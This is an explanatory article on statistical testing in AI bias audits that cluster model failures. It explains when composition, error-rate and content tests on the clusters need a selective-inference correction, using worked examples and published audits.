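# Testing clusters of model failures for group disparities: when a selective-inference correction is needed

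## What does an audit that clusters a model's failures do?

A bias audit checks whether an AI model serves some groups of people worse than others. In the simplest design, the auditor knows the groups in advance. The auditor runs the model on an evaluation set (the prompts, cases or people on which its outputs are scored), counts the wrong or harmful outputs, and compares the failure rates of groups such as women and men. In another design, a computer first sorts the failures into clusters of similar items, and the auditor then looks at who or what each cluster contains. If a group seems over-represented in a cluster, the auditor runs a significance test on the same evaluation set.

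An ordinary significance test assumes that somebody fixed the hypothesis before looking at the data, but these audits use the same evaluation set to find a hypothesis and to test it. Selective inference methods keep p-values and confidence intervals valid in that situation. Some clustering audits go badly wrong without such a correction and others do not need one, depending on what information went into the clustering, what the auditor tests, and how the auditor chose which cluster to report.

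### Why auditors cluster

Often the auditor has no group labels to work with. Article 9 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe what can go unnoticed as a result. Between 2012 and 2023 a Dutch government agency scored students for the risk that they had received a college grant improperly. The scoring rule used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. It nonetheless put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage, for more than ten years, before anyone noticed. Holstege and colleagues clustered the students without any data on origin. The worst-treated cluster held more students in vocational education who lived close to their parents,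 and national statistics then tied that profile to migration background. (They used a bias-aware method, which builds the clusters partly from the model's own decisions and brings problems of its own.)

Clustering can also reveal disparities that nobody thought to look for. Most research on gender bias in image generators had looked at occupations. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, places and objects as well as jobs, and clustered them by meaning. The people generated for lawn mowing and computer gaming were almost all male, and those for baby care and crafting were mostly female.

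Some developers cluster failures because they have more than they can read. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that generates test questions for a language model and concentrates on areas where the model has already gone wrong. The paper distinguishes a failure case, which is one question answered incorrectly, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. The clusters of failure cases are meant to recover the failure modes.

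### The four steps

The auditor first scores the evaluation set, coding each failure as 1 and everything else as 0. ProbeLLM keeps only questions with a checkable answer, so that a failure is a real error and not a dispute about the question. Its search favors questions that the model gets wrong, so the questions are not a random sample and the failure rates are a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

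Next, a language model converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and a clustering algorithm groups the nearby points. With k-means, the auditor chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Hierarchical clustering usually works bottom-up, starting with every item as its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two closest clusters. The merges form a tree, which the auditor cuts at some height to get a few large clusters or many small ones. ProbeLLM uses a third algorithm, HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves isolated points unclustered.

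The auditor also has to decide what goes into the embedding, and current practice varies a lot:

- *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, embeds only the user's side of each conversation. The clusters therefore reflect what people bring to the chatbot and not how it replies.
- ProbeLLM embeds the question together with a description of the error, written by another language model. Huang and colleagues argue that question text alone would group failures by topic and mix up different kinds of mistake.
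- Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, gives the text little weight and groups tasks mainly by which of 18 models fail on them.
- Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, do without embeddings. A language model labels each error and then sorts the labels into categories. About 7,000 failures from 83 models gave 17 categories, "missing required element" among them.

In the third step, the auditor inspects the clusters and picks some of them. ProbeLLM uses a language model for part of this. The language model reads a few typical failures from the cluster, plus a few from its edge paired with similar questions that the tested model got right, and writes a description. Huang and colleagues report ProbeLLM's cluster counts for four models, which had 10 to 19 clusters each, with an average of 11 to 14 failures per cluster. Girrbach and colleagues had 165 clusters of activities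 before merging near-duplicates, and they display the ten most female and the ten most male. This is a sensible way to present a large result, but it is also a selection, which matters once somebody attaches a p-value to a cluster from the top of the list.

The last steps are testing and reporting, and not every project reaches them. Huang and colleagues use their clusters for debugging and do not test them for group disparities. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) go further and compare the users who received different answers. They put the same factual questions to 25 models on behalf of 100 invented users. When asked whether the US-Mexico border is secure, Qwen-3-Max gave two kinds of answer, one opening with enforcement and the other with geography. The users who got the enforcement answer had an average age of 39 and were 51% female, while the others had an average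 age of 21 and were 64% female. Banyas and colleagues conclude that the model links sex and age to political views on the border, but they give no significance test for either difference.

### A running example

In an invented example that later sections reuse, an auditor collects 1,000 chatbot responses to users in group A and 1,000 to users in group B. Of these 2,000 responses, 400 are failures. The auditor embeds the text of the failures and sorts them into eight clusters of 50, one of which consists mostly of medical questions.

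| | Group A | Group B | Total | Share from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| All failures | 188 | 212 | 400 | 47% |
| Medical cluster | 34 | 16 | 50 | 68% |
| Other seven clusters | 154 | 196 | 350 | 44% |

Across the whole evaluation set, the chatbot fails group A 18.8% of the time and group B 21.2% of the time. But in the medical cluster, more than twice as many failures come from group A as from group B. Does this show that the chatbot is biased against group A?

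### What a significance test promises

A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. For the medical cluster, it might be that a failure's group is unrelated to the cluster it lands in. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Banyas and colleagues report a sex difference of 13 percentage points. Even if the two kinds of answer divided the 100 users evenly, the split that makes a difference easiest to detect, a gap at least that large would turn up in roughly one sample in five when sex made no difference. The gap may be real, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

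Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, or false positive. Researchers limit the risk by fixing a significance level in advance, conventionally 0.05. Each individual test then has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true null hypothesis, according to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*. The significance level accounts only for chance. The American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* describes p-values as assessments relative to sampling variation, and not necessarily as measures of practical importance. A tiny disparity can therefore be highly statistically significant in a large evaluation set.

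The 5% also applies to only one test. As the number of tests rises, so does the chance of at least one false positive, a problem called multiplicity. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) describe an experiment with three factors, two with three levels and one with two. Testing every main effect and interaction yields at least one significant result about 30% of the time when there are no real effects. They also cite researchers who scanned a dead salmon during a "mentalising" task and, without correcting for the number of tests, found active spots in its brain. An auditor who tests every cluster against every group attribute faces the same risk of false positives. So does one who looks over all the clusters and formally tests only the most lopsided, because choosing that cluster meant comparing all of them.

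Double dipping is a different fault, though the two often occur together. It means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and then to test it as if it had been fixed beforehand. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a study that finds no overall change in neurons after a manipulation. The researchers then split the neurons by baseline activity, and the quiet ones seem to fire more while the busy ones fire less. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because a neuron that was quiet by chance at the first measurement will tend to be less quiet at the next.

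Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, point out that clustering lets this happen in two ways. The cluster labels come from the data, and the choice of which clusters and features to compare may too. Correcting the test for one does not correct it for the other.

Still, using data twice is not always a mistake. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues against blanket claims that it is, and quotes a qualification that the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues attached to their definition of double dipping. Reuse invalidates a test when, under the null hypothesis, the test statistic depends on the selection criterion. Makin and Orban de Xivry agree that selection is "perfectly justifiable" when the two are independent. The choice of which quantity to test therefore matters a great deal in a clustering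 audit.

### Three tests that are easy to confuse

A composition test compares a group's share of one cluster with its share of a comparison set. It is the natural test for the running example, where A makes up 68% of the medical cluster. The auditor must choose the comparison set, since A makes up 44% of the other clusters, 47% of all failures and 50% of all responses. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) makes a comparison of this type but starts from the groups. It estimates how each demographic group's responses are distributed across clusters of meaning, then measures how much these distributions differ between groups.

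An error-rate test checks whether the model fails more often inside a cluster than outside it. Holstege and colleagues set up such a test. Their null hypothesis is that the most deviating cluster does not differ from the rest of the data, and they advise running the test on people whose data were not used in the clustering. The running example does not yet allow this test, because all eight clusters contain only failures and so have a failure rate of 100%. The auditor would first have to assign the 1,600 successful responses to clusters too. Even then, a significant result would show only that the chatbot does badly on medical questions. It would not show who asks them, because the test does not use the group attribute.

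A content test checks whether the clusters differ in what they are about, for instance whether the word "dosage" is more common in the medical cluster than elsewhere. Geneticists routinely do a similar analysis when they cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. A content test clearly involves double dipping, because the algorithm put similar texts together, so the texts in different clusters will differ whether or not the data contain any real groups.

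Saban's check on the FailureScope clusters runs into this problem. It uses the silhouette score, which is high when items lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Saban shuffled each model's record of passes and failures across the tasks 1,000 times, kept the original cluster labels, and recomputed the score each time. The real data scored 0.140, the shuffled data averaged −0.085, and no shuffle matched the real score. But the algorithm had fitted those labels to the real data and was not rerun on the shuffled data, so even labels fitted to noise would score higher on that noise than on shuffled versions of it. The clusters may well be genuine (Saban has other evidence, from predicting the failures of models left out of the clustering), but the p-value from this test adds little evidence that they are.

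Composition tests do not have that built-in circularity when the clustering used only text, but they have a different weakness, which is that groups of people talk about different things. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested this on PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people who reported their age, gender, religion and other characteristics. Younger users talked more about job search, women more about travel and cooking, and older users more about elections, all differences that involve no model failure.

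Topic also affected the models' answers more than group did. Neplenbroek and colleagues added requests for salary advice to the end of these conversations. The salaries that the model Gemma recommended differed by $1,494 on average between users from the same group who had discussed the same topic, by $1,508 between users from different groups, and by $1,678 between users from the same group who had discussed different topics. The table for the running example leaves out how many medical questions each group asked. If group A asked about twice as many as group B, a chatbot that failed on medical questions at the same rate for everyone would produce a cluster much like the one in the example.

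## Why do clusters found in pure noise differ significantly?

A clustering algorithm set to produce eight clusters returns eight even if the data contain no groups. An ordinary significance test that compares the clusters on the features used to form them then rejects the null hypothesis almost every time, even when the data are pure noise.

### Cutting one variable in half

Suppose an analyst draws 200 values from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All the values come from one population, so there are no groups to find. The analyst cuts the values at the median and calls the upper 100 one cluster and the lower 100 another. (K-means with two clusters would cut in nearly the same place.)

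The upper half of a standard normal distribution has a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the lower half has a mean of about −0.80. The cluster means therefore differ by about 1.60. Each half also has less spread than the whole. Its variance is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, so its standard deviation is about 0.60.

A t-test divides the difference between two means by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. Here the standard error is 0.60 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.085, and t comes to about 18.7. Anything beyond about ±2 is significant at the 0.05 level, and a t of 18.7 corresponds to a p-value of around 10⁻⁴⁵. For comparison, the analyst could have divided the same 200 values into two groups of 100 at random:

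| | Random groups | Median split |
|---|---|---|
| Expected difference in means | 0 | 1.60 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.14 | 0.085 |
| t statistic | Between −2 and 2 in about 95% of samples | About 18.7 |

The t-test assumes groups like those in the middle column. Cutting at the median pushes the means apart and reduces the spread within each group, and both raise t. More data makes this worse because the difference stays near 1.60 while the standard error shrinks. As a result, t grows with the square root of the sample size, and 800 values would give a t of about 37.

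Statisticians have long known that clusters found in pure noise can differ significantly. *Introduction to Clustering Procedures*, in the manual for the statistics package SAS, gives a similar example. If clustering software divides 100 observations from one normal distribution into two clusters, a t-test between the clusters usually gives a p-value below 0.0001.

### Several variables and real data

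With more variables, the algorithm has more directions in which to find separation. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2021) simulated 2,000 datasets, each with 100 points and two features, all drawn from one distribution. They used hierarchical clustering to form three clusters in each dataset, picked two at random, and applied a Wald test. Like the t-test, this test compares the observed difference with what chance would produce between groups fixed in advance. A valid test's p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true, but these were far too small. Because the pair was chosen at random, the clustering alone caused the small p-values, with no contribution from searching for the most striking comparison.

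They found the same thing in real cells. They clustered 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, by the activity of 500 genes and got three clusters of 64, 428 and 108 cells. The Wald test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, close to the smallest number that standard software can represent. A corrected test gave p-values of 0.20 to 0.70. They then mixed 200 cells from each of three different types and repeated the analysis. The clusters matched the types almost exactly, and the Wald p-values were again below 10⁻³⁰⁷, so the uncorrected test did not distinguish one cell type from three.

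Less extreme p-values can be just as unhelpful. Gao and colleagues also clustered 107 female penguins by bill and flipper length. The p-value for a difference between two clusters of the same species was 0.004, and for two clusters of different species it was 0.001. A reader could not tell from these p-values which pair came from the same species.

### How much the signal matters

A confidence interval is supposed to contain the true value a stated percentage of the time. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured how often ordinary 90% intervals do so when the data chose what to estimate. Besides clustering, they looked at regression trees, which divide items into groups with similar outcomes by applying yes-or-no rules to the items' characteristics, and at the simple practice of estimating whichever candidate scored highest (the source of the winner's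 curse). They simulated 2,000 datasets at each of three signal strengths:

| What the interval estimates | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two clusters | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| Mean of a regression-tree group | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Value of the highest-scoring candidate | 0.85% | 77.9% | 88.8% |

For clusters found in noise, the intervals missed the true value almost two times out of three. The median split would miss even more often. Its 90% interval would run from roughly 1.46 to 1.74 and would almost never include the true difference of 0, because all of the separation has to be along the only variable in the data. With several variables, the algorithm can spread the separation among them.

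When the signal is strong, the ordinary intervals have close to their stated coverage. Neufeld and colleagues explain that selection then finds the true structure almost every time, so the hypothesis is effectively fixed in advance. An auditor still needs the correction, because they don't know beforehand how strong the signal is, and a tiny uncorrected p-value doesn't establish that it is strong, as the T cell example showed.

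A strong signal also helps only if the number of clusters suits the data. In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) give an example in which k-means is run with three clusters on data with two real groups. The algorithm has to split one of the real groups, and it separates the halves as cleanly as it can. The two halves have the same population mean, but an ordinary test almost always finds a significant difference between them. Across their simulations, such tests rejected a true null hypothesis in 85% to 100% of datasets. This could easily happen in an audit. If the auditor asks for eight clusters and the failures fall into five natural groups, some of the boundaries between clusters will be real and others will exist only because the auditor asked for eight.

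### What is false about the finding?

The upper half of the 200 values really does have a higher average than the lower half. Anyone can check the arithmetic. So what did the t-test get wrong? It depends on what the analyst takes the result to be about. Bi and colleagues distinguish three possible targets, and the median split gives a different answer to one of them:

| Target | Question | Answer for the median split |
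|---|---|---|
| The selected items | Do the items in the upper cluster have higher underlying means than those in the lower one? | No, every item has an underlying mean of 0 |
| A region of feature space | Do values above the cut average more than values below it? | Yes, by 1.60 |
| A latent type | Did the values come from two populations with different means? | No, there was only one |

For the question about selected items, each observation is an underlying mean plus noise. If you weigh 200 identical parcels on an unreliable scale and split them by their readings into a heavy half and a light half, the halves will have different average readings even though the parcels weigh the same. The difference would disappear if you weighed the same halves again. Gao and colleagues test the null hypothesis that there is no difference between the clusters' underlying means. An interval in the table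 above counts as a miss when it excludes the true difference between those means.

The question about a region is whether everything that falls on one side of a given cut differs from everything that falls on the other. This difference is real and would appear again in new data. If penguins of one species are split at their median bill length, for example, the longer-billed group always has the higher average. Because the cutting rule guarantees this result in every sample, a significance test adds no information.

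A latent type is a hidden category that items belong to, such as a cell type or a species. People who run these tests often want to learn about latent types. So do developers who cluster errors to find failure modes, since the errors in a failure mode are supposed to share a cause, not just fall at one end of a range. But a difference between clusters does not show that they are separate types, because cutting a continuous range anywhere produces clusters that differ. Bi and colleagues warn that a method valid for one target does not automatically work for another, and that dividing a population into groups does not prove that the groups are natural types.

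Evidence for types must come from something other than the difference in means, such as a gap between the clusters. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) proposes testing whether a variable has more than one peak or runs continuously from one cluster to the other. The 200 normal values come from a distribution with a single peak, so a good test should not separate them. Such a test can miss real types, however, because two equally large, normally distributed groups with the same spread form two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

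Another approach is to test whether the data could have come from a single normal distribution. SAS cautions that this test also tends to reject when the data come from a uniform distribution, which is flat and has no clusters. Rejecting one model of ungrouped data is therefore weak evidence that groups exist. According to the same manual, no method of choosing the number of clusters is completely satisfactory.

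Clustering can still be useful for summarizing data. SAS calls this "dissection" when the clustering isn't trying to uncover real groups. An auditor with 400 failures to read may only want to sort them into eight manageable piles, which doesn't require a p-value.

### Content tests on text

In the running example, suppose the word "dosage" appears in 30 of the 50 failures in the medical cluster (60%) and in 14 of the other 350 (4%). A standard test would give a tiny p-value.

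The comparison is useful for describing what the cluster is about, and another auditor who used the same rule on similar failures would probably find the same thing. The p-value adds nothing to this description, because the algorithm grouped the failures by their text. It also doesn't show that medical failures are a separate kind. The failures might shade gradually from prescriptions to vitamins to diets to recipes. K-means would still have split this range somewhere, and "dosage" would still have been more common at one end. If the auditor had asked for twelve clusters, each would have had its own characteristic words.

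Ordinary p-values are still invalid when the algorithm clusters embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and the auditor tests words, because the embedding of a chatbot's response depends on the words in it. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same situation in genetics. A neural network compresses each sample's gene activity into a short list of numbers, an algorithm clusters those lists, and a researcher tests the original genes. Ordinary p-values are invalid here even if somebody trained the network on entirely separate data and then froze it, because the numbers it produces still depend on the genes under test.

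Testing a variable that wasn't used in the clustering does not necessarily help either, because it may be correlated with one that was, as response length may be with topic. In the median split, a second variable with a correlation of only 0.2 with the first would differ between the halves by about 0.32 standard deviations, giving a t of about 2.3, which would usually be called significant. The correlation is real, but it gives no reason to think that there are two kinds of response.

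Neufeld and colleagues report that biologists still commonly run such tests without a correction, citing the introductory tutorial for Seurat, a widely used software package, as an example.

### Shuffling the data without clustering it again

A permutation test uses the data, rather than a textbook formula, to estimate what chance alone would produce. The analyst shuffles the data many times to destroy any real pattern, recalculates the result each time, and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as strong as the real one. This can avoid the problem only if the shuffled data go through every step that the real data did, including the clustering.

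The median split shows why. Suppose the analyst keeps the original labels, "upper" and "lower", and shuffles the 200 values among them. The difference between the groups stays near 0 and never approaches 1.60. After 1,000 shuffles without a match, the analyst would report p < 0.001, even though the data are pure noise. If the analyst instead splits the shuffled values at their median each time, the difference is 1.60 in every shuffle, and the p-value is 1.

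Saban's permutation test for FailureScope has the same flaw because it kept the original labels. The shuffled data had a negative silhouette score on average, as one would expect when the data are shuffled but the labels are not. A negative score means that items tended to lie closer to some other cluster than to their own.

A fair comparison would recluster each shuffled dataset and score the new labels. Saban explains that repeating the clustering 1,000 times would have used most of the experimental budget "without changing the qualitative conclusion". The limited budget may be a good reason to run fewer shuffles, and 99 would be enough to reach p = 0.01. But the claim that the conclusion would not change assumes the result the test was meant to check. The main analysis had a silhouette score of 0.119 out of a maximum of 1, which Saban describes as modest, so clusters fitted to shuffled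 data might not score much lower.

Repeating the clustering after each shuffle would not fix everything. Saban shuffled each model's results separately, which makes one model's failures unrelated to another's. In real results, different models' failures would be related even if there were no clusters, because some tasks are harder than others. Saban classifies 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures. Twelve models also had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled these in with each model's average. Tasks from those three benchmarks therefore resemble one another for reasons unrelated to how models fail, and shuffling breaks up the resemblance. SAS argues that the null hypothesis of permutation tests like this is implausible for any real data, so rejecting it provides no useful information. A more informative test would repeat the clustering and also preserve each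 task's difficulty and its pattern of missing results.

Saban also tested the clusters' stability by resampling the tasks 50 times. Agreement between the resulting clusters averaged 0.99 on an index where 1 is complete agreement. But the median split is also stable, because large samples from a standard normal distribution have medians close to 0, so the cut falls in nearly the same place each time. Bi and colleagues accept stability as evidence that a result is reproducible, but not that the clusters match hidden populations.

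The best evidence for FailureScope comes from models left out of the clustering. Saban removed one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and predicted in which clusters the missing model would fail at least half the time. Saban scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen cluster of this kind above one where the model fails less often. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions based on what most other models did scored 0.74, and predictions based on the most similar model scored 0.88. This test avoids the circularity of the permutation test because the missing model's results did not shape the clusters.

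The results are good evidence that failures carry over from one model to another. The score of 0.74 suggests that much of the pattern is general difficulty, and the rise to 0.88 suggests that similar models also share particular weaknesses. But the results provide little evidence about whether the boundaries between the clusters are in the right places, because Saban compared ways of making the predictions but did not repeat them with other groupings of the tasks, such as grouping by benchmark.

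## When can clusters be tested on the same data without a selective correction?

An auditor can test a cluster on the data that produced it if the clustering did not use the variable under test. Saban's permutation test went wrong because it shuffled the data that the algorithm had clustered. In the running example, an auditor would instead shuffle the users' group labels. The algorithm formed its eight clusters from the text of the failures alone, so running it again after the shuffle would return the same clusters.

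The medical cluster therefore needs no correction for the clustering, as long as the auditor did not pick it because of its share of group A.

### Why shuffling the group labels works

Write X for the embeddings, E for the failure codes and A for the group attribute. The argument has four steps:

1. The clusters are a function of X and E. With the same embeddings, failure codes and random seed, the algorithm returns the same clusters no matter which group each user belongs to.
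2. Under the null hypothesis, A is independent of X and E taken together. What a response says and whether it failed give no information about the user's group.
3. Now hold X and E fixed. The clusters are then fixed too, but the group labels are as random as before. Statisticians call such labels exchangeable: every way of dealing 188 A labels and 212 B labels to the 400 failures is equally probable.
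4. The auditor can therefore work out how often a fixed set of 50 failures would receive at least 34 A labels by chance. Fisher's exact test does this with a formula, and a permutation test does it by shuffling the labels many times.

A composition test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, even when the clusters are unstable or formed from pure noise. A content test on the same clusters would reject almost every time.

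The test also controls the selective type I error, which is the chance of a false rejection among the datasets in which the auditor would have chosen this hypothesis. Neufeld and colleagues argue that inference on data-driven hypotheses should aim for this kind of guarantee. Here the test needs no selective correction to provide it, because the p-value is valid for any fixed X and E, including those that produce a medical cluster.

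The same reasoning applies in genetics, where researchers often discard uninformative genes to reduce the number of tests. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, show when this is safe. If a gene's values are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, any filter that ignores the order of the samples is independent of a standard rank-based test between the groups. In data from 79 leukemia patients, discarding the genes that varied least increased discoveries by up to 50%. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* proves more generally that a researcher may build the null hypothesis from the data if the statistic used to build it carries no information about the quantity under test.

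Step 2's assumption is stronger than necessary for the running example. All 400 items are failures, so A only has to be unrelated to the text among the failures. Group A's lower failure rate across the whole evaluation set (18.8% against 21.2%) does not violate this condition.

The group attribute can also come from clustering, if that clustering uses separate data. An auditor without group labels might cluster the users by their account histories and the failures by their text. *Are Clusterings of Multiple Data Views Independent?* (2019) develops a test for whether two such clusterings are related. *Co-Clustering Multi-View Data Using the Latent Block Model* (2024) uses a permutation test for the same purpose, shuffling the items in one dataset relative to the other. Shuffling doesn't change the fitted clusters in either dataset, so the analyst only has to re-estimate how the two sets of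 clusters overlap.

### The p-value for the medical cluster

Group A accounts for 47% of all failures, so a random set of 50 would contain 23.5 failures from A on average. The medical cluster contains 34. The probability of exactly k is

P(k) = C(188, k) × C(212, 50 − k) / C(400, 50),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the probabilities from k = 34 to k = 50 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0012. Including results at the low end that are at least as improbable gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0022. A normal approximation that treats the 47% as a known constant gives about 0.003.

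*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) uses the same formula to look for parts of a test set where a model does unusually badly. In one example, a credit model was right on 230 of 300 cases overall but on only 14 of the 21 with a particular credit history, which gave a one-sided p-value of 0.193. If the group had been twice as large with the same accuracy (28 of 42), the p-value would have been about 0.04.

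Alternatively, an auditor can shuffle the 400 group labels 9,999 times and count how often the medical cluster's share is at least as unusual as the real one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that a permutation p-value is valid for any test statistic the analyst fixes before seeing the data. The real arrangement counts as one of the permutations, so the p-value can never be zero.

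The null hypothesis also depends on the comparison set. Comparing the medical cluster with the other seven, where A accounts for 154 of 350 failures, is the same test as comparing it with a random draw from all 400. Comparing it with all 2,000 responses, half of them from A, gives a p-value of about 0.015, but this result depends both on which group fails more often and on what the failures are about. An auditor who tries both comparisons and reports the smaller p-value has used the data to choose the hypothesis.

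The p-value of 0.0022 is valid if the auditor chose to test the medical cluster for a reason other than its composition, such as the harm bad medical advice can do. An auditor who looked through all eight clusters and picked the most lopsided would have to correct for eight tests. Even a valid p-value shows only that group and topic are related among the failures, which could happen because the groups ask about different things.

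### Testing failure rates

The same argument works for an error-rate test if the clusters depend on X alone. Holding X fixed also fixes the clusters, and if failure is unrelated to X, the failure codes are exchangeable.

Suppose the auditor clusters all 2,000 user prompts without looking at how the chatbot responded. One cluster contains 200 travel questions, of which 60 led to failures (30%). The other 1,800 prompts led to 340 failures (19%). Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0003, which needs no correction for the clustering.

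Some prompts are harder than others, both inside and outside the cluster, so most auditors will want to test the weaker null hypothesis that the average chance of failure is the same inside the cluster as outside it. The failure codes are then not exchangeable, but an ordinary comparison of two proportions still works in large samples because, if anything, it overestimates the variance. For example, if 50 of 100 prompts never cause a failure and the other 50 each cause one 40% of the time, the average failure rate is 20%. The usual formula then gives the number of failures a variance of 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16, but the true variance is 50 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12.

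X has to describe the model's inputs, not its outputs. If the auditor embeds responses and counts refusals as failures, the algorithm will probably group the refusals into a cluster with a failure rate near 100%. The AI companion audit described earlier avoided this by embedding only the user's side of each conversation. ProbeLLM's embeddings include a description of the error, so an error-rate test on its clusters would need a correction.

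### Which tests need a correction

The table assumes that the auditor chose the cluster and all the settings without looking at the quantity under test.

| What the clustering used | What the auditor tests | Correction for the clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the failures | A group's share of one cluster | None |
| Text and failure codes of all items | A group's share of one cluster | None, if the null hypothesis is that group is unrelated to both |
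| Prompts or other model inputs | The failure rate inside a cluster against the rate outside | None |
| Prompts or other model inputs | The difference in failure rates between two groups inside a cluster | None |
| Failure codes, responses or descriptions of errors | The failure rate inside a cluster against the rate outside | Needed: test on new items, or use a method that accounts for how the clusters arose |
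| Text | The words or topics of that text | Needed: conditional p-values or data thinning |
| The group attribute, or a score derived from it | A group's share of one cluster | Needed: cluster again without it, or repeat the clustering after every shuffle |

Chen and Gao explain that conditional p-values compare the result only with datasets that would have produced the same clusters. Data thinning splits each observation into independent parts, one for finding clusters and one for testing.

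The remedy in the last row works because a permutation test can use any statistic fixed in advance, including the group's share after running the whole pipeline. For each shuffle of the group labels, the auditor recalculates every score that depends on them, clusters again and records the group's share. This takes more computing than keeping the clusters fixed, but the test stays valid however the pipeline uses the labels. The auditor also needs a rule for choosing which cluster to examine in each shuffle, because the medical cluster may no longer exist.

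Single-cell biologists face the same choice when they compare patients with and without a disease. They cluster cells by gene activity, then test whether some cell types are more common in one group. Bioconductor's *Multi-condition analysis*, a chapter in a guide to widely used genetics software, acknowledges that this uses the same data twice but considers it "probably fine" in most cases, because the clustering doesn't use each cell's condition. A footnote makes an exception for data in which one condition contributes many more cells than the other, because that condition will then determine the cluster boundaries.

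In an audit, that exception affects what the auditor can find more than it affects false positives. If the groups' texts do not differ, it makes no difference to the clusters which group is larger. If the texts do differ and 95% of the failures come from group A, the clusters will mostly reflect distinctions within A's failures, and a problem specific to group B may be split across several clusters.

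The Bioconductor guide's greater concern is whether another team, with new data, would find the same cluster and give it the same name, which no p-value from a single clustering can show. The guide suggests processing each sample separately and matching the cell types afterwards, but notes that hardly anyone does this because it is so laborious. An auditor could do a smaller version by clustering two batches of failures separately and checking whether a medical cluster appears in both.

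### How the group attribute gets into the clustering

The obvious way for group membership to influence the clusters is for the auditor to include it as a feature. If the auditor gives it enough weight, k-means with two clusters will return the two groups, and the composition test will produce a tiny p-value whatever the failures are about.

A derived score can do the same thing less visibly. Suppose the auditor adjusts for the groups' different failure rates by subtracting each group's rate from its members' failure codes. Every failure from A then scores 1 − 0.188 = 0.812, and every failure from B scores 1 − 0.212 = 0.788. Because the score has one value per group, it is equivalent to the group label. The two values differ by only 0.024, but auditors usually rescale features to have equal variance before clustering, which puts the groups two standard deviations apart.

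The group attribute can also appear in the text. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five language models, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Here the auditor assigns the group, so group is unrelated to the rest of the application. If names don't affect the model's responses, group is unrelated to those too, and the exchangeability argument holds by design. But an analyst clustering these applications would have to remove the names before computing the embeddings. Otherwise the clusters could separate the names, and a composition test would detect a group difference that the auditor created by assigning them.

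The attribute may also affect which clusters the auditor chooses to test. If the auditor ranks clusters by overall failure rate and compares the groups within the worst ones, whether the ranking uses the attribute depends on how the overall rate is calculated. Take a cluster with 20 prompts from group A and 200 from group B, where both groups have a true failure rate of 20%. The pooled rate, all failures divided by all 220 prompts, does not use the group labels. The simple average of the two groups' rates does, and about 91% of its random variation comes from the 20 prompts from A, so it tends to be high when A's rate is high by chance. Its correlation with the difference between the groups (A's rate minus B's) is about 0.82, so an auditor who picks clusters by this average will keep finding disparities against the smaller group.

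Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warn about a similar problem in brain imaging. A researcher might select brain regions by their summed response to two stimuli, then test the difference between the responses. Using a sum for selection and a difference for the test does not guarantee that the two are independent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also simulated a more obvious mistake, in which they selected a region because it responded more to stimulus A than to stimulus D and then compared A with B. The region responded equally to A and B, yet the test was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations. They also surveyed 134 brain imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 42% contained at least one analysis in which the selection and the test were not independent.

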